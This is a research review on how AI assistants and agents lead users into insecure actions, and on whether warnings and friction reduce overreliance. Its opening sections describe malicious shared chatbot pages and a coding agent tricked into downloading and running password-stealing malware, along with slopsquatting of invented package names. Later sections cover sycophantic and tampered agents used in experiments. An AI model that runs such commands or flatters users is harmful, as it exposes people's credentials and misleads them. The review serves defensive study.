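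This was one conversation with one chatbot, and Oakley is a critic of such advice, so the test doesn't show how often assistants get these things wrong. The commands did no damage. Oakley worries that answers like these train people to paste commands they don't understand, a habit that attackers rely on.

### A search for disk space

The attack that Huntress investigated on 5 December 2025 began when a Mac owner searched Google for how to free disk space. Two links near the top of the results led to chatbot conversations on the subject, one on ChatGPT's site and one on Grok's. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation, which had numbered steps, a neatly formatted command, and assurances that the command "safely removes" files and "does not touch your personal data".

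The owner pasted the command into the terminal. A prompt for the system password appeared, as it might during real maintenance, and the owner typed it in. Nothing on the screen suggested that anything had gone wrong.

The command had fetched Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, a program that steals passwords and money. AMOS checked the owner's password in the background, saved it and used it to take full control of the Mac. It looks for cryptocurrency wallets and for passwords in web browsers and Keychain, the Mac's own password store. If it finds either of two popular wallet apps, it replaces the app with a fake that asks for the recovery phrase, which is all a thief needs to take the money. If someone stops AMOS, it starts again within a second, and it also runs again after the Mac restarts.

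The instructions this owner found on the genuine ChatGPT site came from criminals. Chatbots let people share a conversation as a web page, and the criminals had prepared this one and got it placed high in the search results. They deliberately exploited people's trust in ChatGPT, so a lower error rate would not have protected the owner.

Huntress names five layers of trust that the attack used:

- **Search engine:** people take a place at the top of the results as an endorsement.
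- **Platform:** both links led to the chatbots' real sites.
- **Format:** the page looked like any other conversation with a chatbot.
- **Content:** real maintenance sometimes does require terminal commands.
- **Behaviour:** people routinely paste commands from forums and chatbots.

Each kind of trust is fairly reasonable by itself. The error was to extend trust in the site to words a stranger had put there. Lee and See would say this trust has low specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between an assistant's answer and a page that displays one.

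Oakley re-enacted the attack on a virtual Mac for The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* and found some warning signs, although Huntress writes that it had "no red flags". Part of the command was scrambled to hide where it led. The password request read "System Password:" and displayed the password in plain text, whereas a real one in the terminal reads "Password:", followed by a key symbol, and shows nothing as the user types. Oakley, following the steps as an ordinary user might, was a little surprised by the request but went ahead because it looked genuine.

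Cues therefore remained, but they were useful only to someone who knew what a normal command and a normal password request look like.

Attackers used the same method with other brands in 2026. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) describes sponsored search results that led to shared conversations on the real site of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The attackers presented these conversations as official installation guides. TechRepublic's *Mac Users Warned Over Fake Claude Install Instructions* reports that one carried the name "Apple Support". 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* covers a variant that used a copy of Anthropic's help site with altered installation instructions.

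Technical skill may not protect people from these traps. Trend Micro tracked a campaign that posed as several AI coding tools. It thinks the campaign reached people who are less suspicious of commands because they use them often. Anthropic banned the accounts responsible and disabled the shared conversations after Trend Micro reported them.

Nobody knows how many people have installed malware because of such pages. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* reports about 25,000 total views of several malicious pages on Claude's site, but many of those viewers may not have installed anything.

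An assistant could also recommend a fake download page without detecting that it is fake. In June 2026 Microsoft described one such page for DeepSeek V4, a Chinese language model. Attackers put it on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours of the model's preview in April, with the real company's logo and genuine test results. They also included a file written for AI-assisted search tools to read. Microsoft lists AI-assisted search among the ways people found the page, but its published rankings cover only GitHub, Bing and Google, where the page was at or near the top, so they don't show how often assistants recommended it.

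### When an agent runs the command

With an agent, an assistant that can also act, the user may not need to paste anything. On 23 April 2026 Field Effect, another security company, detected AMOS on a Mac whose user was working in Cursor, a program for writing software, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Attackers had tricked the user into having the agent download and run the malware. The download came from a web address associated with an earlier campaign of fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code.

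The agent downloaded the file, made it executable and ran it. The malware then displayed a fake macOS prompt asking for the user's password to make changes. This prompt was one of the few cues left for the user to notice, and it looked like the ones Mac users see regularly. The malware collected passwords, access keys and wallet data and uploaded them less than two minutes after the first download. It then installed a second program, with a name similar to those of Apple's own software, to keep access to the Mac.

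The attack was hard to spot partly because the agent carried out every malicious command. Coding agents routinely download scripts and open many files in quick succession, and this agent continued with harmless tasks while the malware ran. An agent may ask the user to allow an action, but a request to allow a harmful download can look much like the requests before it. Field Effect recommends auditing sensitive commands, such as those that download files, but accepts that checking every command is not always practical.

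### Package names that models invent

Assistants can also lead people to malware by mistake. Language models sometimes recommend packages with plausible names that don't exist. If nobody has published a package under the invented name, the installation fails with an error message and does no harm. But an attacker can ask a model many questions, note the names it invents and publish malware under one of them, a tactic known as slopsquatting. The same command then installs the malware, and the user sees a successful installation.

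Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It received 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems rather than from people following an assistant's advice.

Spracklen and colleagues presented the largest early measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the packages with lists from PyPI and npm, the main registries for the two languages. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

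An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model repeats it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the measurement in April 2026 with five newer models and checked the names against the live registries in November.

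| Model | Invented, as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The five models were recent when Churilov tested them, but their makers have since released others.

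Churilov concludes that these models invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got many of their package names by asking each model which packages its code required, while Churilov took the names from the code and the installation commands. Churilov also lowered every rate by roughly a fifth from the paper's earlier versions, largely because those versions had counted some correct code as an error. The models in the study could not look packages up, and an assistant that searches a registry before answering may invent far fewer names.

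Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39 percent of the packages named by a small DeepSeek model did not exist, and for the programming language Rust the figure was 49 percent. Checking that a package exists does not ensure that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from two small models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

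Different models also invent some of the same package names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) suggests that newer models tend to make one-off errors in names and don't converge on a single invented package. But in Churilov's data, 104 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 5 percent, came from all five models, and those names made up 42 percent of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' assistants, although the registries block some of these names.

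Attackers do not seem to have exploited this widely. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1 percent. One of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. If models suggest the registered names about as often as the other invented ones, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to one of these packages, and most of them may be harmless. The risk would rise if attackers concentrated on the names that models repeat most.

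The models also kept recommending at least 23 names that had hosted malware, even after the registries had removed it.

### Insecure code and false confidence

Software can also be unsafe because of how someone wrote it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks that involved security. Thirty-three had an assistant built on an early OpenAI model, and 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web.

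The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks. When asked to add a student's name and age to a database, 36 percent of people with the assistant wrote code that an outsider could have used to tamper with the database, compared with 7 percent of those without it. The 7 percent was one person out of 14, so the size of the gap is uncertain, although the difference was statistically significant. Results were mixed on a task in the programming language C.

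People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Among them, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code, with average trust ratings of 3.9 and 1.3 on a task about restricting access to files. Trust may have made people less careful, but they rated their trust after doing the work, and people who knew more about security may have had better reasons to doubt the assistant.

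The study is now mainly of historical interest because its model is several generations old. A similar experiment from the same period, which Perry and colleagues cite, reached no clear result on security. Later work has often tested models' output without involving the people who use it. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 real requests for security advice and put each one to five models ten times. GPT-5.5 gave a good enough answer to 98 percent, and Llama 4, an open model, to 47 percent. Language models did the scoring, and some commercial models gave contradictory advice when asked the same question again. Even so, an assistant that is right as often as GPT-5.5 could well improve people's security. Studies have not yet tested whether it makes them overconfident, as the early model seemed to.

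### What happens to ordinary users' habits

Evidence about people who don't write code is thinner still. *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* (Kayser-Bril, March 2026), an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes the case that chatbots worsen people's security habits as "largely theoretical". It reports no study of how language models affect the digital hygiene of non-programmers.

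Kayser-Bril also asked computer repair shops in Germany how often they saw customers who had followed bad instructions from a chatbot. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had seen none. Alexey Lavrov, who runs tests and repairs in Munich, had seen several. Chatbots had told people with damaged hard drives to run tests and restart repeatedly, which can make the damage worse. Three shops can't show how common the problem is, and a repairer may never learn where a customer got the idea. People whose passwords have leaked may not visit a repair shop.

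The second study by Lit and colleagues, from October 2025, fills part of the gap. Fifteen people who were not security professionals set up a Windows computer for a new job from home. A chatbot advised them on five tasks, covering passwords, antivirus software, the firewall, encryption and the screen lock. For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly replaced it with one they had trained to give bad advice. Eight people followed all of its bad advice and four followed some.

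In a task that involved installing software, the bad chatbot recommended running several antivirus programs at once, saying that one might catch what another missed, but such programs can interfere with each other. Of the six people whose trust the researchers recorded for this task, four trusted the advice, and one called it "a smart move". The false reason matched what they already believed. People were more suspicious when the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, a feature they knew from their own computers.

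Across all five tasks, the researchers classed people as distrusting the bad chatbot in 17 of 28 cases, but some of those people still followed its advice. One participant, who had no experience to go on, followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". The good chatbot also made some unplanned mistakes, such as suggesting very long delays before the screen locked. Some participants noticed that this advice was odd, but nobody questioned the chatbot's mistaken claim that two antivirus programs could safely work together.

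Participants had few alternatives to the chatbot, since they had no internet access and the instructions presented it as the employer's own source of security advice. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have done better with a search engine or a colleague. It also lasted one session, which is too short to reveal a change in habits.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. Up to a third behaved in ways that might help an attacker, but the survey did not measure how chatbots' advice affected their other security habits. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), ten people carried out a guided security check of an agent and afterwards understood its risks more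 concretely. The study tested a remedy and doesn't show how the agent had affected their behaviour beforehand.

A direct test would assign some people to use an assistant for computer problems and others to use ordinary web search, then follow both groups for months. Researchers could record what each group installed, how often people ran commands they couldn't explain, and how many got malware. They would also have to count the problems the assistant solved safely, including those that might otherwise have sent people to a disreputable download site.

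## What warnings and disclaimers change, and what they do not

Many chatbots display a line near the text box warning users, without interrupting them, that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from chatbots. They count such general notices among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but find that they have the weakest and most mixed effects. A notice may not protect the organisation much either. The review describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

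Most of the messages researchers have tested with AI are closer to general disclaimers than to warnings about a particular danger, although the researchers usually call them warnings. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what a good warning could do than readers might expect from that term.

### The stages a warning has to pass

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed a widely used account of how warnings work, the Communication-Human Information Processing model. In a simplified version of the model, a warning usually has no effect unless a person notices it, understands it, believes it and is motivated enough to act on it.

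Suppose an assistant puts this warning above a command: "This downloads and runs a program from an unknown site; don't paste it unless you know who runs the site." The laptop owner may skip straight to the command. An owner who reads the warning may not understand that the program could copy their passwords. One who understands may take it for legal boilerplate. One who believes it may not know how to find out who runs the site, and may paste the command anyway because the disk is still full.

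The losses add up quickly. If 80 percent of the people who reach each of the four stages get through it, the share who end up acting on the warning is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

The numbers are invented, but they show why improving one stage may do little. Larger type helps people notice a warning but doesn't help someone who can't check the site. The stages also affect each other, since a person who has decided that a message is boilerplate is less likely to look at the next one.

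A passive notice, such as a line under the text box, lets people carry on without responding, while an interrupting one stops them until they choose something. Interruption mainly helps people notice the warning. It also adds friction, so an experiment that compares the two kinds of notice can't easily separate the effect of the words from the effect of being stopped.

### Browser warnings

Some of the best evidence that warnings can work comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings, using data that Chrome and Firefox had collected from ordinary users. Each warning replaced the web page, so people had to make a choice before they could reach the site. The table shows how often they clicked through anyway.

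| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may spread malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

At least three-quarters of the malware warnings therefore kept people away from the site for that visit. This was better than many security researchers expected, since earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore most warnings.

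The high figures in the last row are harder to interpret. When a browser can't confirm a site's identity, the cause is often a mistake by the site's owner, such as letting a certificate expire. Many of the people who clicked through were therefore probably right to do so, and the data don't show how many were wrong. Firefox also required more clicks than Chrome to get past this warning, and it could remember a user's decision, so its users saw fewer repeats. Either difference might help explain why Chrome's rate was twice as high, but people choose their own browsers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

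The malware warning had advantages over a disclaimer under a chatbot's text box. It named a particular danger, appeared only when the browser had a reason to suspect the site, and offered a safe choice that required no expertise, which was to leave. An assistant's disclaimer appears whether the answer is a synonym or a command that erases a disk, and the advice to "check important information" leaves the reader to work out what to check and how.

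### How attention fades

Even a well-designed warning can get less attention the more often people see it. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues have studied this effect, called habituation, partly by scanning people's brains. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they showed people the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision fell sharply at the second viewing and further after that. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

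Weaker brain activity doesn't prove that people are ignoring a message, because a familiar sentence also takes less effort to read. The group's later work, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), is more useful because it also recorded behaviour. Attention to repeated warnings declined over a five-day working week, though it partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people saw warnings about risky permissions as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by, but the decline was smaller among those whose warnings changed in appearance.

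The timing of a warning also affects whether people heed it. In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson, Vance and colleagues varied what people were doing when a security message appeared. People disregarded it 74 percent of the time when they were about to close a web page, 79 percent when they were watching a video and 87 percent when they were copying a confirmation code. They paid more attention when the message came at a natural pause. Copying a command from a chat window into a terminal is similar to copying a code, so an alert at that moment may get little attention unless it stops the paste.

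A disclaimer under every answer is especially prone to habituation, in which users stop noticing a message they see repeatedly. Its wording and position never change, a heavy user may see it dozens of times a day, and harm rarely follows. An agent that keeps asking for permission creates a similar problem, called approval fatigue. Experiments on AI warnings tend to last less than an hour, so participants see a message they have not yet learned to ignore. The measured effects are therefore probably larger than the same message would have after a month.

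### Doubting the AI and following it anyway

A person can also notice, understand and believe a warning without acting any differently. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. Each of 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute from their own life, such as a time when they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no label. For the other three, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

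- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI focus on this kind of disclosure. The two fuller banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, if you picked at random one person who saw the banner and one who saw none, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55 percent of the time. If the banner had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

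None of the banners clearly changed how right people thought they had been in the dispute, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

The paper's title overstates the contrast. The strongest banner lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11, though only the second result was statistically significant. The plausible range for the first runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. It includes reductions larger than 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a worthwhile effect remains possible. The evidence against a worthwhile improvement is stronger for making amends, where the estimate for the same banner was almost exactly zero and the plausible range excluded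 an improvement of 0.15.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one reason the labels had little effect on people's judgement. The banner gave people a reason to rate the chatbot lower, but it did not make them feel any less understood or cared for, and feeling that way may be what persuades them. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. Participants who believed the warning may also have had no way to act on it, since they could not look up who was right in a quarrel with a friend and had only the chatbot to talk to in the conversation.

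Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which measures such as a general disclaimer made people more sceptical of AI overall but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods it had produced.

### Does a disclaimer help people choose?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how a disclaimer affects both overreliance and under-reliance. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers arranged for good and bad advice to appear at similar rates. One group saw the advice as it was, and each of the others saw it with one change:

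- **Disclaimer:** a sentence after the advice began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighted uncertainty:** red and pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an option without naming it or, for the jars, left out the final calculation.

The table gives results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

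| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three changes reduced overreliance, although the reduction from the disclaimer was only borderline statistically significant. Highlighting and implicit answers also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved appropriate reliance, which the researchers measured as the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following incorrect advice. That ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

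This is a surprisingly good result for the simplest of the three measures, but there are reasons not to rely on it heavily. Bo and colleagues tested that ratio twelve times, across three changes, two tasks and several definitions of following an estimate, and only this test was significant (p = 0.04). If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result. The tests are not independent, so that figure is only a rough guide. The disclaimer also did not significantly change how many questions people got right.

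In the jar task, the disclaimer made people more hesitant but no more discerning. The share who almost fully adopted a harmful estimate, meaning one no closer to the truth than their own first guess, fell from 32 to 21 percent. The share who did so with a helpful estimate also fell, from 47 to 39 percent, though that drop was not significant. Leaving the answer implicit did more damage, reducing the share who moved towards a helpful estimate at all from 91 to 67 percent, probably because many didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

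Highlighting may have failed because participants did not understand what it meant. The colours showed the probability the model had assigned to each word, not how likely a claim was to be true, and the researchers did not tell participants how they had chosen the words to highlight. A model can assign a low probability to "big" because "large" would fit equally well, yet assign a high probability to a wrong number. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the advice alone.

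The disclaimer may have worked better on the logic questions because people could act on it by rereading the passage and testing the argument against it. They could not count the beans, which were partly hidden. All the participants had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which is unusual in ordinary use and may itself have made them more critical.

### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

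In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people a task in which checking was even easier. Participants played doctors and sorted images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all images with a 60 to 40 split between the two colours in one particular direction. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up its mistake.

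In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read beforehand that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another group read that 80 percent were correct, and a third group read neither. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, replaced the percentages with a general message that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

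| Experiment and group | First 60 images | Last 25 images, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| First: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups did better than the unwarned ones in every experiment, but the evidence is weaker than that pattern suggests. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was that people who read "20% wrong" did better than people who read no figure, and only in the later part of their work with the AI. They did not differ significantly from people who read the AI's accuracy instead, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that stating the error rate works better. Vicente and Matute mention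 earlier studies that compared the same two wordings and also found no difference.

The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment, but the same wording had no significant effect in the third. There, the error rate while the AI was giving advice was 32 percent with the warning and 35 percent without it. Warned participants still did far worse on these images than people who never had the AI, who made this error only 4 percent of the time.

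Vicente and Matute emphasise the results after the AI was removed. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning continued to make more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not differ significantly from those who had never used it. Nor did the warned group differ significantly from the unwarned group. These results are consistent with the warning keeping people from absorbing the AI's mistakes, but only a larger experiment could show that it does.

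In the first experiment, people who had read no figure for the AI's error rate estimated it at 22 percent, closer to the true 17 percent than either of the other groups, yet they made the most errors. A message about error rates may help more by prompting people to look for mistakes than by telling them something new. In the second experiment, 93 percent of the warned group reported noticing mistakes by the AI, compared with 82 percent of the unwarned group.

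The warnings did not make people worse on images that the AI labelled correctly. This is weak evidence that warnings don't cause harmful under-reliance, because people could classify most of those images almost perfectly by eye and so could reject the AI's advice and still answer correctly. A laptop owner who rejects a correct command usually lacks the skill to solve the problem without it.

### Alerts that stop the work

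In the experiment closest to the problem of software, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents in a simulated workplace. Each person completed three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, replying to email and getting advice on which software package to add to a project. In every task, an attacker had tampered with the agent or with the information it used, so that it misled the user while appearing to do its job. Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

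| Type of message | Sensed a problem |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder with every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

These figures include people who answered "unsure". Far fewer could correctly describe what had gone wrong. The share was 2.7 percent with the notice at the start and appears to be 17.2 percent with the alert, although the paper is inconsistent about which of the two measures the second number belongs to.

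When the agent's output was suspicious, an alert appeared and would not go away until the user acknowledged it, but in three cases out of four people still reported nothing unusual. A real detection system would miss some attacks and raise false alarms, so people would have less reason to take its alerts seriously.

Only 24 percent of participants confirmed that they had noticed the message at the start, so it could have had only a limited effect. The experiment can't show whether it had any effect, because every group saw some kind of message. It shows only that the other two messages did better than one that most people overlooked.

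The group sizes are also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their tables list 183, 60 and 60. The results are probably based on the numbers in the tables, since only those give the overall rate of 14.1 percent. If so, the reminder and the alert were each tested on 60 people. The ranking of the three messages is plausible, but the difference between 20 and 25 percent is too small to show that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

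The alert's effect depended heavily on the task. Compared with the notice at the start, it raised the share of people who sensed a problem from 6 to 40 percent when they were writing a cover letter and from 10 to 50 percent when they were searching the web. The share rose only from 8 to 15 percent when they were comparing travel options and from 9 to 15 percent when they were handling email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. Someone can reread a letter in a minute, but confirming a fare or the origin of an email takes longer. This explanation fits other studies, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. The 60 participants were spread over three sets of tasks, so each alert figure covers only about 20 people, which makes 40 percent about eight people and 15 percent about three.

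People who missed the problem often trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminders or the alert. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the messages as a sign that the system was protecting them. In the alert group, people who sensed nothing wrong also rated the experience as more pleasant than people who sensed a problem (4.59 compared with 3.96).

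If warnings raise trust in this way, they do the most harm to people who miss the problem despite being warned. But the rise in trust may have other causes. A better message helps the more suspicious people notice the problem, so those who still miss it may be more trusting to begin with. Their average trust could then rise further than in the other groups even if the message had no effect on them. People may also trust an agent more because they think it has just done a good job, whatever message they saw. A group that saw no warning would have helped to separate these explanations.

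### Why the results differ

The messages differed most clearly in how specific they were. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the sentence "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether medical students took its advice on a diagnosis. In another experiment, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A description of typical failures tells readers which answers are worth checking, while a general notice gives them the same reason to doubt every answer. Readers need to know which answers are worth checking to reduce their overreliance without increasing their under-reliance by as much.

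Specific wording is not enough by itself. The fuller banners on the flattering chatbot described exactly what it was doing to the reader as it happened, and still had little effect on what people concluded. Nor has anyone shown that people are more careful with subjects they know to be risky. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied only the subject and kept the rest of the design the same. It is therefore unknown whether a notice saying that AI often gets commands wrong would make people check commands but not recipes.

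The timing of a message also seems to matter, though the studies don't fully agree. The notice at the start did worst in the agent experiment, but the general warning about tissue images also came at the start and worked in one of two experiments. That warning appeared on its own screen, just before a single task that took about 14 minutes. The agent notice came before three unrelated jobs, and most people didn't register it. A message given once probably needs to come shortly before the decision and be clearly about it. Repeating it with every answer solves that problem but brings back habituation, which Bo and colleagues expect would weaken their own disclaimer in long-term use.

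Whether a warning works probably depends more on how easily people can check the advice than on how the warning is worded. Warnings looked most useful when people could compare the advice with something in front of them, such as an image, a passage of text or a letter. They did little when the answer was hidden, laborious to confirm or a matter of judgement. Most people who ask an assistant for a terminal command can't judge it by looking at it, so they can't follow a warning to "verify this command".

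Browser warnings avoid this difficulty by giving people something safe to do without any checking, and a warning about a command could do the same. It could point the laptop owner to the computer's built-in storage settings, which do much of the same job without a terminal, instead of asking them to inspect the command. None of the experiments on AI described here tested such a message, and an assistant may not write one reliably.

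Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision). They found that nearly every study measures reliance, but few directly measure scepticism or verification. Li and colleagues would count it as a success if someone sensed a problem with an agent but carried on, while Bo and colleagues would count it as a success if someone rejected wrong advice on a whim.

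Using less AI output is not necessarily an improvement. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with an AI that suggested text. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart cut the share of the essay written by the AI by an average of 20 percent. But most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on those values, so rejecting biased suggestions can't fully explain the drop. In a personal essay, using more of one's own words may be good in itself. But if a user pasted a fifth fewer installation commands, that alone wouldn't show whether they had avoided the harmful ones.

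## Delays and steps that make people think first

People can ignore a warning, but friction makes them wait or do something before they can see or use an AI's answer. Designers hope this will lead people to think about whether the answer is right. Some do, but others only try to get past the obstacle.

### Three kinds of friction

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) reviewed 24 recent papers on friction in areas such as social media, programming lessons and decision support. Most of the 73 designs they counted required the user to contribute something, restricted access to content, or reshaped what the system showed. They then built two chatbot designs of each of these three kinds.

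One form of friction is a **required contribution**, where the user must write or decide something before the AI answers. In the simplest version, people give their own answer, see the AI's, and can then change their mind. This gives them their own reasoning to compare with the AI's, and a disagreement may make them curious about which answer is right. In User Echo, one of Chen and Gero's designs, people draft a tentative reply to their own question before the chatbot responds. In another, Think Multiplier, a request must be at least 20 words long, and the chatbot's reply is only about half as long as the request.

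**Restricted access** hides the AI's answer at first or shows it only briefly. The user may have to click a button or wait to see it. Hold Reveal blurs the chatbot's reply unless the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands. Timer Lockout shows the reply for 15 seconds at a time and disables copying. A delay gives people time to form their own idea, which they can then test against the AI's answer. Having to make an effort each time they view the answer may also make them consider whether they need it.

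With **reshaped output**, the AI responds at once, but in a form that the user can't adopt without finishing the reasoning. Less is More limits the chatbot to one sentence per turn. Elenchus responds only with questions. The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested also belong here because they left out the conclusion.

The categories overlap. Think Multiplier, for example, also shortens the output, and Chen and Gero placed four of the 73 designs in two categories.

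*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) explains that designs that hold back a recommendation are meant to make people consider the options and trade-offs for themselves. It also points out that the information people get in the meantime usually explains only the option the machine has chosen, so it gives them little help in thinking about the others.

### Answering first, asking or waiting

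Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before researchers applied them to AI. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", for example, are meant to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether similar steps would reduce overreliance on AI, and much of the later work builds on that experiment.

The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested both. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

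Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked to see it.
- **Update:** the person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

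Each person worked under two of the conditions. The table combines the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | AI, shown at once | AI, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
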